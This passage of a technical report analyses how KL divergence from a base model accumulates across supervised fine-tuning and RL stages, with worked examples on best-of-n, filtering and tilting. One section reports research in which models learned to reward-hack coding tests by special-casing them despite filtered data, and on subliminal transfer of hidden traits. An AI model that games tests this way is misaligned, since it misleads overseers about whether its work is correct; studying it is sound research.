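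The bound applies to the demonstrations and does not necessarily hold for the reference divergence, which averages over the SFT model's own responses. The divergence for the demonstrations equals the reference divergence only if the SFT model reproduces the writers' distribution exactly.

### How much of the distance is style

A figure of 80 nats is far larger than the 3 nats from a filter that keeps one sample in twenty, but much of it probably reflects format and tone. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had tuned models answer 1,000 instructions and checked where the base model ranked each token. They counted a token as shifted if it fell outside the base model's top three. They tested three pairs of base and tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, and two of the tuned models had gone through SFT only. In these pairs, just 5–7% of tokens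 had shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "However" and "Here", or words that begin a refusal.

A few tokens can account for a large divergence. If all 80 nats in the example fell on 6% of the 200 tokens, each of those 12 would contribute 6.7 nats and be about 800 times more likely after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also found that the KL divergence per token fell as a response went on. Once an answer had opened with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could supply the facts on its own. Their ranks come from text that the tuned models wrote, and human demonstrations are probably less predictable throughout. These results therefore make a stylistic explanation plausible but don't measure its share of the nats.

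Prompting experiments support the same explanation. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, base models given three fixed examples and a system prompt matched or beat some tuned versions, including the SFT-only Mistral-7b-Instruct. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) supplemented such examples with hints about what the response should contain. The base models' responses then resembled those of tuned models as closely as the tuned models' responses resembled each other.

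Even so, style can raise the proxy score. Lin and colleagues observed that people often dislike plainly styled answers even when the facts are right, so they rewrote their three examples to be better structured and more engaging. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that tuned models leave out irrelevant material and give longer responses, each covering information that the base model would spread over several. Raters may well reward both changes. How much of the 80 nats counts as optimization therefore depends on which stylistic changes raise the score, and the loss alone does not identify them.

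A demonstration's distance from the base model doesn't show how useful it is either. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger benchmark gains. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it reflects the entropy of the text as well as its divergence from the model. The result is still evidence against assuming that demonstrations far from the base model necessarily teach it more.

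### Choosing writers who agree with the raters

OpenAI hired and instructed InstructGPT's writers in ways that made their demonstrations likely to score well under the later reward model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They checked how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank model responses by quality, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. They also had candidates write responses to sensitive prompts and graded these from 1 to 7, with a rough cut-off of 6.

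Ouyang and colleagues hired a team that wrote the demonstrations, ranked the responses for the reward model and did the main evaluations. Its members went through onboarding, followed detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but below them for the final evaluations.

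The data processing inequality limits how far the screening test can move the demonstrations. Suppose one applicant in ten passed (an invented rate) and those who passed shared the work equally. The demonstrations can then differ from what the whole pool of applicants would have written by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats per response, because screening changes only who writes. If the demonstrations lie 80 nats from the base model, most of that distance would remain with almost any competent writers following the same instructions. The instructions can move the responses much further than the screening can, and no similar rule limits their effect.

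The writers also seem to have had fairly common tastes. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. One labeler's demonstration is therefore likely to have qualities that a reward model trained on other labelers' preferences would score highly.

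### When approval and accuracy come apart

Selecting demonstrations for raters' approval can do harm where that approval differs from true quality. Ziegler and colleagues cautioned early on that evaluating a model with the same pool of raters who trained it shows only that the model fits their judgments. According to OpenAI's summary of that work, labelers preferred copies of an article's first three sentences to the trained models' summaries, and the models were probably exploiting simple rules of thumb like this one.

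In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a clearer case in supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT conversations and question-answer sets. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as good as or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then scored the models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions.

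| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Broad imitation training copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the LLaMA base model's outputs and 98% of outputs after the most imitation training. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model did too in 13% of cases before imitation training and 81% after. Using GPT-4 instead of crowd workers as the judge gave the same trends, so automatic grading would not have revealed the problem.

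This combination of high approval and falling accuracy resembles overoptimization, and it appeared before any RL run in which KL would have been counted. But the experiment does not show that selection for approval caused the fall. Gudibande and colleagues did not filter the examples by rating, although raters' preferences had already shaped ChatGPT. They attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmark. They also warn that training a weaker model on answers that go beyond its knowledge can train it to guess. The study's firmest result is that people without special expertise can approve of a model without noticing that it has become less accurate.

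In contrast, Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's responses, compared with 41% of GPT-3's, on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt. That comparison includes the effect of RL as well as SFT. The labelers could check each claim against the prompt, which Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers often could not do. Approval may be a good proxy unless checking requires outside knowledge.

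More recent evidence also gives little reason to assume that careful curation guarantees quality. Harada and colleagues compared LIMA, a small dataset known for its careful curation, with Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of mostly machine-written responses. With 1,000 examples from each, LIMA brought no substantial gains over the other two.

Training now relies more on copying from other models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes that train many specialist models and distill several teachers into one model. Raters can influence such a model without grading any of its examples if their preferences shaped its teachers. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models picked up ChatGPT's caution along with its tone, and produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew.

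### What expert writers can add

Some demonstrations are good without having been selected by a proxy. For example, a mathematician may write a correct proof directly instead of choosing among a model's samples by score. The proof may be very unlikely under the base model, which rarely gets the mathematics right. Training on such proofs could move the model many nats away from the base model and towards what the developers want.

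Gudibande and colleagues' targeted training shows that fine-tuning can improve accuracy when the examples contain the right material. They had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. Harada and colleagues found that training on mathematical datasets particularly improved performance on mathematical benchmarks. No expert wrote demonstrations for either experiment, so these results support the argument only indirectly.

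Good demonstrations could even make a later KL budget safer. Suppose the base model has a one in a million chance of giving a response that the reward model scores far too highly, and training on expert answers lowers this to one in ten million. A policy that gives only such responses would then be at least 16.1 nats from the reference model, instead of 13.8. The demonstrations could be 80 nats from the base model whether SFT had made these responses rarer or more common.

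How widely the argument applies depends on the source of the proxy's errors. Some are found only in the reward model, such as a high score for a string of repeated words that no person would like. Writers who never see the model's scores can't learn these errors. Other errors come from the raters, such as trusting a confident tone, and writers who pass a test of agreement with the raters' judgments may well share them. The reward model's errors can still affect the SFT model if developers use its scores to choose examples or checkpoints, as OpenAI did when it picked InstructGPT's final SFT model.

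## What changes when a model is trained to copy selected samples

The formulas for best-of-n sampling and pass/fail filters describe the samples a developer keeps. The reference model is trained to imitate those samples, and it can end up closer to the original model than the samples are, or much further away.

### From winners to weights

Let π be the original model, π_n the distribution of best-of-n winners and π_SFT the model trained on them. As with human demonstrations, the average SFT loss on the winners is an entropy plus a KL divergence:

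E_{y∼π_n}[−log π_SFT(y | x)] = H(π_n) + KL(π_n‖π_SFT)

Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL term. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result from the gradients. If the KL term reached zero, the copy would match the winners' distribution exactly, and its divergence from the original model would be log n − (n − 1)/n.

The network learns one token at a time. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) write the KL over whole responses as a sum of KLs over next tokens, each computed after an opening that the teacher wrote. In best-of-n training, those openings come from the winning samples. The copy doesn't practice continuing its own openings, so if it departs early from the winners' style, it can end up in text that its training never covered. Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to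 imitate larger ones on mathematics problems, and its average accuracy was 1.8 points higher when it trained on openings it had written than on the teacher's.

The fine-tuning loss and a KL budget measure different divergences. Training lowers KL(π_n‖π_SFT), the divergence of the selected samples' distribution from the fine-tuned model. A KL budget that uses the original model π as its base measures KL(π_SFT‖π), which a low loss doesn't determine.

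### Falling short and overshooting

A copy trained on few examples or stopped early makes only part of the change from π to π_n. A copy trained on best-of-16 winners might learn which responses to favor but get the size of the change in their log odds wrong.

| Change learned from best-of-16 winners | Equivalent n | KL from original, in nats | Average percentile | Largest increase in probability |
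|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8.5 | 1.26 | 89.5 | 8.5 times |
| All | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1 | 16 times |
| Double | 31 | 2.47 | 96.9 | 31 times |

Overshooting can also have little to do with the score. If the dataset has one winner per prompt, a network with enough capacity reaches the lowest training loss by giving each winner a probability of 1. If a winner has 48 tokens and each had a probability of one half before training, this moves the network 33 nats from its starting point on that prompt, while selection alone accounts for 1.84 nats. Few developers train that far, but many make several passes over the data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

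Repeated passes can also make a model overconfident on new prompts. If fine-tuning sharpens the model as much as a temperature of 0.7 did in the earlier two-token example, the most probable 48-token response becomes about 90 times more likely, whether or not it scored well on the proxy.

The selection formulas give no value for prompts outside the SFT set. A developer who selects only among essays may also change how the model writes code or answers medical questions, because the same weights produce all of these. Measuring KL on the training prompts would not detect that change.

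### Why the limit of n no longer holds

The limit of n holds for selected samples because they come from the original model. The trained copy generates its responses directly, so nothing enforces the limit.

The training data doesn't guarantee that the copy stays within this limit either. Suppose the responses whose proxy scores are badly wrong have a combined probability of one in a million. Each best-of-16 winner then has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being one of them, so a set of 10,000 winners has at least an 85% chance of containing none. How likely these responses become after training then depends on how the network generalizes from the other examples. If the winners tend to sound confident, for instance, the copy may learn to sound more confident everywhere, including in kinds of response that selection almost never picked.

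The copy can fit almost perfectly and still make the badly scored responses much more likely. If KL(π_n‖π_SFT) is only 0.01 nats, the copy could give them about 1% of its probability, 10,000 times their original share. The loss barely penalizes this because it averages over the selected samples, which almost never include these responses. Averaging over the copy's own responses, as KL(π_SFT‖π_n) does, would lower the worst case to about 0.25%. These figures are limits on what the loss allows, and ordinary training errors would be unlikely to fall entirely on one rare set of responses. But a developer who wants to rely on the limit of n has to test whether the trained model stays within it.

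### Fine-tuning on passing samples as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered samples maximizes a lower bound on the objective of RL. Let R(y) be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 if it fails, and let p be the pass rate of the model π that wrote the samples. RL without a KL penalty tries to maximize J, the average of R over the trained model's own responses. The argument has three steps:

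1. Rewrite J as an average over the original model's responses, weighting each by the ratio u = π_SFT(y)/π(y).
2. Replace u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u.
3. Drop the failing responses, whose reward is zero.

With π_pass as the distribution of passing samples, this gives

J ≥ p · (1 + E_{y∼π_pass}[log π_SFT(y) − log π(y)])

Only log π_SFT depends on the weights being trained, so maximizing the right-hand side is the same as SFT on the passing samples. The bound can also be written as

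J ≥ p · (1 + log(1/p) − KL(π_pass‖π_SFT))

The derivation requires nonnegative rewards. Qin and Springenberg also assume that the trained model produces only responses that the data source could have produced. They drop the constant terms from their final inequality. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) also drop them in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, but keep the pass rate as a factor. Dropping the constants does not affect training, but it makes the inequality trivial for text, because a pass rate cannot be negative and an average log-probability cannot be positive.

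With the constants restored, both sides of the bound equal p before training, so any fall in the average loss over all possible passing samples guarantees that the model's pass rate rises above p. A fall in loss on the training examples alone doesn't guarantee this.

Qin and Springenberg point out that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the data source. A model that perfectly copies the passing samples always passes, so J is 1. For an original pass rate of 50%, the bound gives only 0.85, and for a pass rate of 2% it gives 0.098. The bound is therefore a poor guide to the gain on hard prompts, where the filter selects most strongly.

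When rewards are noisy, the bound and J also have different maxima. In Qin and Springenberg's example, a data source pulls two levers equally often, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. The better lever accounts for two-thirds of the successful pulls, so a model that copies those pulls perfectly chooses it two-thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. The model's KL divergence from the source is 0.06 nats. RL without a penalty would learn to pull the better lever every time, which gives a divergence of 0.69 nats. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training only on successes keeps a model near the source of its samples, which limits its progress until the developer samples again.

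The result supports treating SFT on filtered samples as optimization of whatever the filter measures, but it doesn't make the two training methods identical. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) argues that the lower bound does not establish that their gradients are precisely equivalent. *GFT* (2026) derives an exact equivalence, but the reward is 1 only when a response reproduces the demonstration word for word, and each success is weighted by 1/π_SFT(y). This weight makes SFT update the model strongly on demonstrations to which it assigns low probability.

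A reward for matching the demonstration can be defined for any dataset, even one that nobody selected for quality, so calling SFT a form of RL is not evidence that a particular reference model has been optimized for the proxy. Whether it has depends on how developers chose the examples.

Several methods tighten the bound by changing how much each example counts. Qin and Springenberg give more weight to examples that have become likelier during training, and clip the weights because extreme values make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues studied dynamic fine-tuning, which weights examples by the model's own probability for them. On medical questions, the trained model drifted far from the base model in KL divergence because training kept concentrating on examples that were already likely. Their method, anchored fine-tuning, adds a penalty for this drift. The table gives average accuracy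 on three medical benchmarks after training LLaMA-2-7B on the same 10,000 examples.

| Training method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.4 |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.4 |
| Ordinary SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 29.2 |
| Anchored fine-tuning | 42.0 |

How far a model moves and what it gains depend on the training method as well as the examples. An estimate of the reference divergence based on the selection rule leaves out that method.

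### Training directly towards best-of-n

A developer who wants a single model to reproduce best-of-n can use more information than the winners contain. Sessa and colleagues compare three objectives. Minimizing the forward divergence, KL(π_n‖π_SFT), is ordinary SFT on the winners. The backward divergence, KL(π_SFT‖π_n), averages over the copy's own responses and penalizes responses that best-of-n would rarely return. Minimizing it is equivalent to RL with the log of the score's percentile as the reward and a KL coefficient β of 1/(n − 1). BOND trains on the third objective, the Jeffreys divergence, which is a weighted average of the other two.

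| Method | Divergence from best-of-n, or training signal |
|---|---|
| SFT on winners | Forward KL |
| Variational best-of-n | Backward KL |
| BOND | Jeffreys divergence |
| BoNBoN | SFT on winners, plus a preference for the best response over the worst |

Sessa and colleagues tested the objectives on news summaries, using a T5 language model and a reward model that scored each summary's consistency with its article. They estimated percentiles from 16 samples per prompt and used best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 as targets. The Jeffreys objective reduced both forward and backward KL. Training on forward KL alone reached lower score percentiles than training on backward KL or the Jeffreys objective, which is direct evidence that SFT on winners can fall short of its target.

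J-BOND, the method used for larger models, repeatedly trains the model toward the best of two samples from a slowly moving copy of itself. On Gemma 7B, it achieved higher reward at a given KL from the reference than ordinary RL did at any of four penalty strengths. The best J-BOND checkpoint scored 54.2% on grade-school mathematics problems and 31.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.4% and 26.6% for the best RL checkpoint. These scores compare each method's best checkpoint, so they don't show the difference at equal KL.

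In J-BOND, updating the moving copy a little at every step raised reward as much as replacing it every 50 steps, but with significantly less KL divergence. Neither the final reward nor the value of n is enough to determine a trained model's KL.

Variational best-of-n, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, uses only backward KL and a fixed n. The BOND team tested its own version of the method with n from 4 to 512, and that version achieved less reward for its KL than J-BOND. Because the original method needs many more samples per prompt, the team's version used a crude estimate of the percentile from two samples. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the original method performs when it is practical to draw those extra samples.

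Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch's BoNBoN (2024) also trains on the worst of the n responses, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Sessa and colleagues describe the method but did not test it. Le Roux and colleagues warn that DPO can improve its objective while making the preferred response less likely, if the rejected response's probability falls further. BoNBoN's additional SFT on the best responses should work against this.

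The direction of the KL also affects how useful the copy is as a starting point for RL, because a more accurate reference model can leave RL with less to explore. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, backward KL gave average accuracy 2.45 points higher than forward KL but made the small model's outputs much less varied. After a 4-billion-parameter teacher was used to train the small model on long responses that began with the small model's own openings, the backward-KL version fell from about 45% to 36% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark during RL, while the forward-KL version rose from about 40% to 45%.

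### Self-distillation and lost diversity

A model that perfectly copies filtered samples preserves the relative probabilities of the responses that pass. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer with probability 30%, another with 20%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Filtering raises the two correct answers to 60% and 40%, at a KL of 0.69 nats from the original model. A model that always gave the first answer would pass just as often, but its KL would be 1.20 nats.

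*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports that one training method tends towards the second outcome. The model answers a question, and a copy of the model, the teacher, receives a correct answer, often one the model wrote earlier. The teacher then computes probabilities for each token of the new answer, and training moves the model towards those probabilities. The teacher favors answers that resemble the one it received, and that answer is more likely to be common than unusual.

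The ideal result of self-distillation provably reweights the original model's responses by how much the sampled correct answers raise each response's probability, instead of by the reward. Two equally correct answers keep their original relative odds under ideal KL-penalized RL, but the self-distillation result shifts those odds towards whichever answer the samples support more.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, an RL method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On four sets of science questions, they measured accuracy with one attempt and the share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts.

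| Model and training | One attempt, % | 16 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation improved single answers but made repeated attempts less useful. In a separate task, models had to find paths through a graph, and the training graphs offered both short and long routes. Self-distilled models relied on the short routes and failed completely on a test set that required a wider range of routes. Supplying more varied correct answers from other models did not solve the problem. Token entropy was not a reliable warning sign, because on the science questions it was higher for the self-distilled models than for the GRPO models.

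The result does not directly apply to SFT on selected samples, because that method has no teacher that is given the answer. The proof also assumes a fixed teacher, while the teacher in the experiments changed during training. Still, the result means that one-attempt accuracy is an incomplete check on a reference model, since a narrower model can score just as well.

### What a filter leaves behind

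Filtering removes responses that fail a check, but the passing responses can still carry other traits of the model that wrote them. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with coding problems. They gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that encouraged hacking, meaning writing code that passes the tests by treating them as special cases. They sampled ten attempts per problem, selected solutions that did not hack, and filtered out any hacks that remained. They then trained a model on the remaining solutions without that prompt.

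The trained model hacked more than before, even on problems from the same distribution. The dataset had only 146 examples, so ariana_azarbal checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. An earlier multiple-choice version, which needed no judge, had produced the same effect. Mislabeled examples are therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

The filter checked only the final code, so the selected samples had clean solutions but often included reasoning about the tests. According to the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% identified a test as incorrect. SFT taught the model to reproduce this reasoning along with the solutions. Training on the answers alone would show how much of the effect came from the reasoning, and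 ariana_azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test.

The size and direction of the change depended on the starting model. Training on the same kind of data made GPT-4o hack more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. In every case, the model still hacked more than one trained the standard way, with the original prompt left in place. One commenter objected that this comparison is weak because a model trained with the prompt may simply learn to follow it.

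Reading the reasoning would not catch every such trait. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal and wrote replies such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group found it in a small Gemma model.

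Here the change appeared on prompts unrelated to the training data, where a selection formula would predict no divergence. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, the risk depends on both how developers train the reference model and where its samples come from. According to ariana_azarbal and colleagues, subliminal learning cannot fully explain the hacking result, because GPT-4o-mini's solutions also raised hacking relative to standard training in other base models.

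For samples from an already optimized teacher, a pass/fail filter has a simple effect on the accounting. If the teacher's pass rate is p, the kept samples' divergence from the original model π is

log(1/p) + E_{y∼kept}[log π_teacher(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

The first term comes from the filter, and the second is the teacher's own change, averaged over the samples that passed. Suppose the teacher is 14 nats from π, as the larger summarization model is from its reference, and half its samples pass. If the passing samples are typical of the teacher, their distribution is about 14.7 nats from π, only 0.7 of which comes from the filter. A filter can reduce the second term by removing the responses on which the teacher has changed most, as removing hacks presumably did, but it leaves any change that the check doesn't cover.

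Both experiments used prompts to alter the teacher, so neither measured what a model learns from the samples of a teacher that RL has optimized against a reward model. They do show that samples that pass a check can still carry the teacher's habits.

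## How divergence adds up over successive stages

Suppose selecting SFT examples puts the reference model 2 nats from the base model, and RL then takes the final model 8 nats from the reference. Even with simple assumptions about the scores, the final model can be anywhere from 2 to 18 nats from the base model, not necessarily 10.

The exact rule follows from the definition of uncounted divergence:

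KL(π‖π_base) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_{y∼π}[log π_ref(y | x) − log π_base(y | x)]

The last term is the uncounted divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* splits a divergence in the same way to compare best-of-n with exponential tilting. It rewrites the log ratio between the two using each one's log ratio to the original model. The result is the sum of best-of-n's divergence from the original model, a term that depends on the average reward, and a constant.

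The two stages' divergences add up to the total divergence only if the log ratio of π_ref to π_base has the same average over the final model's responses as over the reference model's.

### A limit on the uncounted part

Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely. If the reference model is an exact best-of-n sampler, its log ratio to the base model is therefore at most log n for every response. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so

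uncounted divergence ≤ log n

This last step is new to this report. It assumes nothing about π, so the limit holds for any proxy, method or amount of KL in the later training. For best-of-16 the limit is 2.77 nats, compared with a reference divergence of 1.84 nats. Uncounted divergence has no similar lower limit. A final model that always gave the base model's median response would have an uncounted divergence of −7.6 nats, because best-of-16 makes that response about 2,000 times less likely.

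An exact pass/fail filter leaves no failing responses in the reference, so the reported divergence is infinite if the final model can produce one. If the reported divergence is finite, every response from the final model passes, and the uncounted divergence is exactly log(1/p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 2%, this is 3.91 nats.

Exponential tilting has a bounded effect only if the score is bounded. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that tilting changes a response's log-probability by at most the range of the score divided by β. If a reference came from tilting by a score between 0 and 1 with β = 0.1, its uncounted divergence could not exceed 10 nats.

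The reference divergence alone does not limit the total divergence. Suppose SFT raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to 10% and scales down all the others equally. The reference divergence is 1.75 nats, slightly less than for best-of-16. If RL then makes the model always give that response, the reported divergence is 2.30 nats and the total is 20.7 nats. An exact best-of-16 sampler could not have raised the response's probability above 16 in a billion, but a model trained on the winners could exceed that limit.

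### How far the total exceeds the sum

Suppose the reference is an exact tilt of the base model by some score s, with strength λ. The log ratio of the reference to the base model is then λ·s(y) minus a constant. When we average this over the final model's responses and subtract its average over the reference's, the constant cancels:

uncounted divergence − reference divergence = λ · (E_π[s] − E_{π_ref}[s])

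The total divergence therefore exceeds the sum of the two stages' divergences by λ times the rise in the SFT score during later training. If later training lowers that score, the total is below the sum. This formula is also new here. It requires the reference to be a tilt but holds for any final model.

Best-of-n fits the formula too, because it is an exact tilt of the log percentile with λ = n − 1. The total divergence exceeds the sum of the stages' divergences by an amount that depends on how strongly the first stage selected and how much further the score could rise afterward.

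### Best-of-n followed by best-of-m

If a reference model samples exactly from best-of-n, applying best-of-m to its responses with the same proxy selects the best of nm samples from the base model, because each of the m candidates is already the best of n. Sessa and colleagues use this fact to build strong selection from small steps, and *Faster WIND* (2024) proves the case in which every round uses the same n.

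The total divergence is the best-of-n formula evaluated at nm, or log(nm) − 1 + 1/(nm). Subtracting the values for the two separate stages leaves

total − sum of the stages = (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m)

This is always less than one nat. The calculation is new to this report and assumes that scores are continuous and that responses are too rare to repeat. The table gives three ways to reach best-of-256.

| First stage, then second | Reference divergence, in nats | Reported | Uncounted | Total |
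|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, then best-of-64 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 1.37 | 4.55 |
| Best-of-16, then best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 2.71 | 4.55 |
| Best-of-64, then best-of-4 | 3.17 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 4.55 |

The final distribution is the same in every row, but the reported divergence ranges from 0.64 to 3.17 nats. The uncounted divergence equals log n − (1 − 1/n)/m, which approaches log n as m grows. It is already close to that limit in the first two rows.

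The excess stays small because best-of-n leaves little room to raise the score it tilts by, which is the log percentile. A winner's log percentile averages −1/n and can't exceed zero, so the average can rise by at most 1/n. Multiplying that rise by the tilt's strength, n − 1, gives less than 1.

Raw scores narrow in the same way. If the base model's scores are normally distributed, the winners of best-of-16 have a standard deviation slightly more than half the original. The first stage of best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 original standard deviations, and the second by only about 1.1.

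### Tilting with normally distributed scores

Successive tilts by the same score also combine into one. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β₁) and later by exp(r/β₂) is the same as multiplying it once by exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂), so the strengths 1/β₁ and 1/β₂ add. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives that k stages with the same β match a single stage with β/k. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, derive the same result for image generators and call it accumulated tilting.

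The resulting KL depends on the distribution of the scores. If they are normal with standard deviation σ, tilting with strength λ raises the average by λσ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the models equals the divergence between their score distributions, which is λ²σ²/2. Strengths add, and the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so the square roots of the divergences add:

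√total = √K₁ + √K₂

where K₁ is the reference divergence and K₂ the reported divergence.

With σ = 1, for example, selection at β = 0.5 has a strength of 2, and RL at β = 0.25 has a strength of 4. Separately, the two stages have divergences of 2 and 8 nats, but together they have a strength of 6 and a divergence of 18 nats. The reported divergence includes only the 8 nats from RL, which leaves 10 nats uncounted, five times the reference divergence. Further RL increases the uncounted part without limit. If the reported divergence rises to 32 nats, the total is 50 nats and 18 are uncounted.

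Unlike best-of-n, tilting normally distributed scores does not reduce their spread, so the second stage can raise the average score as easily as the first did. Each unit of that increase adds λ nats to the uncounted divergence.

Written out, the total is K₁ + K₂ + 2√(K₁K₂). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain the same expression in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* as the largest possible total for any three normal distributions when both steps are small. For larger steps, they prove that changes in variance can produce a higher total. Steps of 2 and 8 nats could then give as much as 66 nats. To reach that maximum, SFT would have to multiply the variance by 6.9 and RL by another 20, both without changing the average. Selection for high scores would not normally do this, so 66 nats is a poor estimate for that case.

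### Repeated pass/fail selection

When developers filter responses with a test and later apply the same test, the second filter removes nothing because every remaining response already passes. The second stage therefore adds no divergence, and the total stays at log(1/p), where p is the fraction of the original responses that pass.

If the second filter uses a different test, the two divergences add exactly. Suppose 20% of the base model's responses pass the first test and 10% of those also pass the second. The stages have divergences of 1.61 and 2.30 nats, which add up to 3.91 nats, or log 50, because one response in 50 passes both tests.

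Tilting by a pass/fail score is gentler than filtering, because it leaves some probability on failures. Shu and colleagues give the new pass rate as

p′ = pa / (1 + p(a − 1)), with a = exp(1/β)

Tilting therefore multiplies the odds of passing by a. It does not change the relative probabilities among passing responses or among failing ones, so the KL divergence depends only on the old and new pass rates. The divergence rises towards log(1/p) as the new pass rate approaches 100%, and more tilts cannot raise it above that limit.

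The table follows two equal tilts from a pass rate of 2%, with a = 49, which corresponds to a β of about 0.26.

| Model | Pass rate, % | KL from previous model, in nats | KL from base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | – | 0 |
| After first tilt | 50 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| After second tilt | 98 | 0.60 | 3.74 |

The total divergence is twice the sum of the divergences of the stages. The excess of 1.87 nats equals the strength of the first tilt (log 49, or 3.89) times the 0.48 rise in the pass rate during the second. The excess can therefore be larger than for best-of-n, although the total remains below 3.91 nats. A third tilt would raise the pass rate to 99.96% and add almost nothing.

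The size of the excess on a pass/fail task therefore depends on how often the reference model already passes. If SFT leaves a pass rate of 50%, later training can still raise it substantially, and the log ratio that SFT produced then applies to many more responses. Later training can raise a pass rate near 100% only slightly, so the total divergence is close to the sum of the two stages' divergences.

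### When the two stages use different proxies

Developers may select SFT data with human grades and then train with RL on a reward model. To extend the calculation, let both scores be normal across the base model's responses to a prompt, with a joint normal distribution and a correlation of ρ. Tilting by one score raises the average of the other in proportion to ρ and leaves both standard deviations and the correlation unchanged. The total, in a derivation new here, is

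total = K₁ + K₂ + 2ρ√(K₁K₂)

With a reference divergence of 2 nats and a reported divergence of 8, it gives these values:

| Correlation between proxies (ρ) | Total divergence, in nats | Uncounted divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6 | −2 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 | 18 | 10 |

Adding the divergences from each stage gives the correct total only when the proxies are uncorrelated. If their correlation is below −0.25, RL undoes enough of the earlier selection to make the uncounted divergence negative.

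The formula can also be read geometrically. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study normal distributions that differ only in their means, and measure the distance between them in units of their shared spread. KL divergence is half the square of this distance. Steps of 2 and 8 nats therefore have lengths of 2 and 4, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Together they cover a distance of 6 (18 nats) if they point in the same direction, and 4.47 (10 nats) if they are at right angles.

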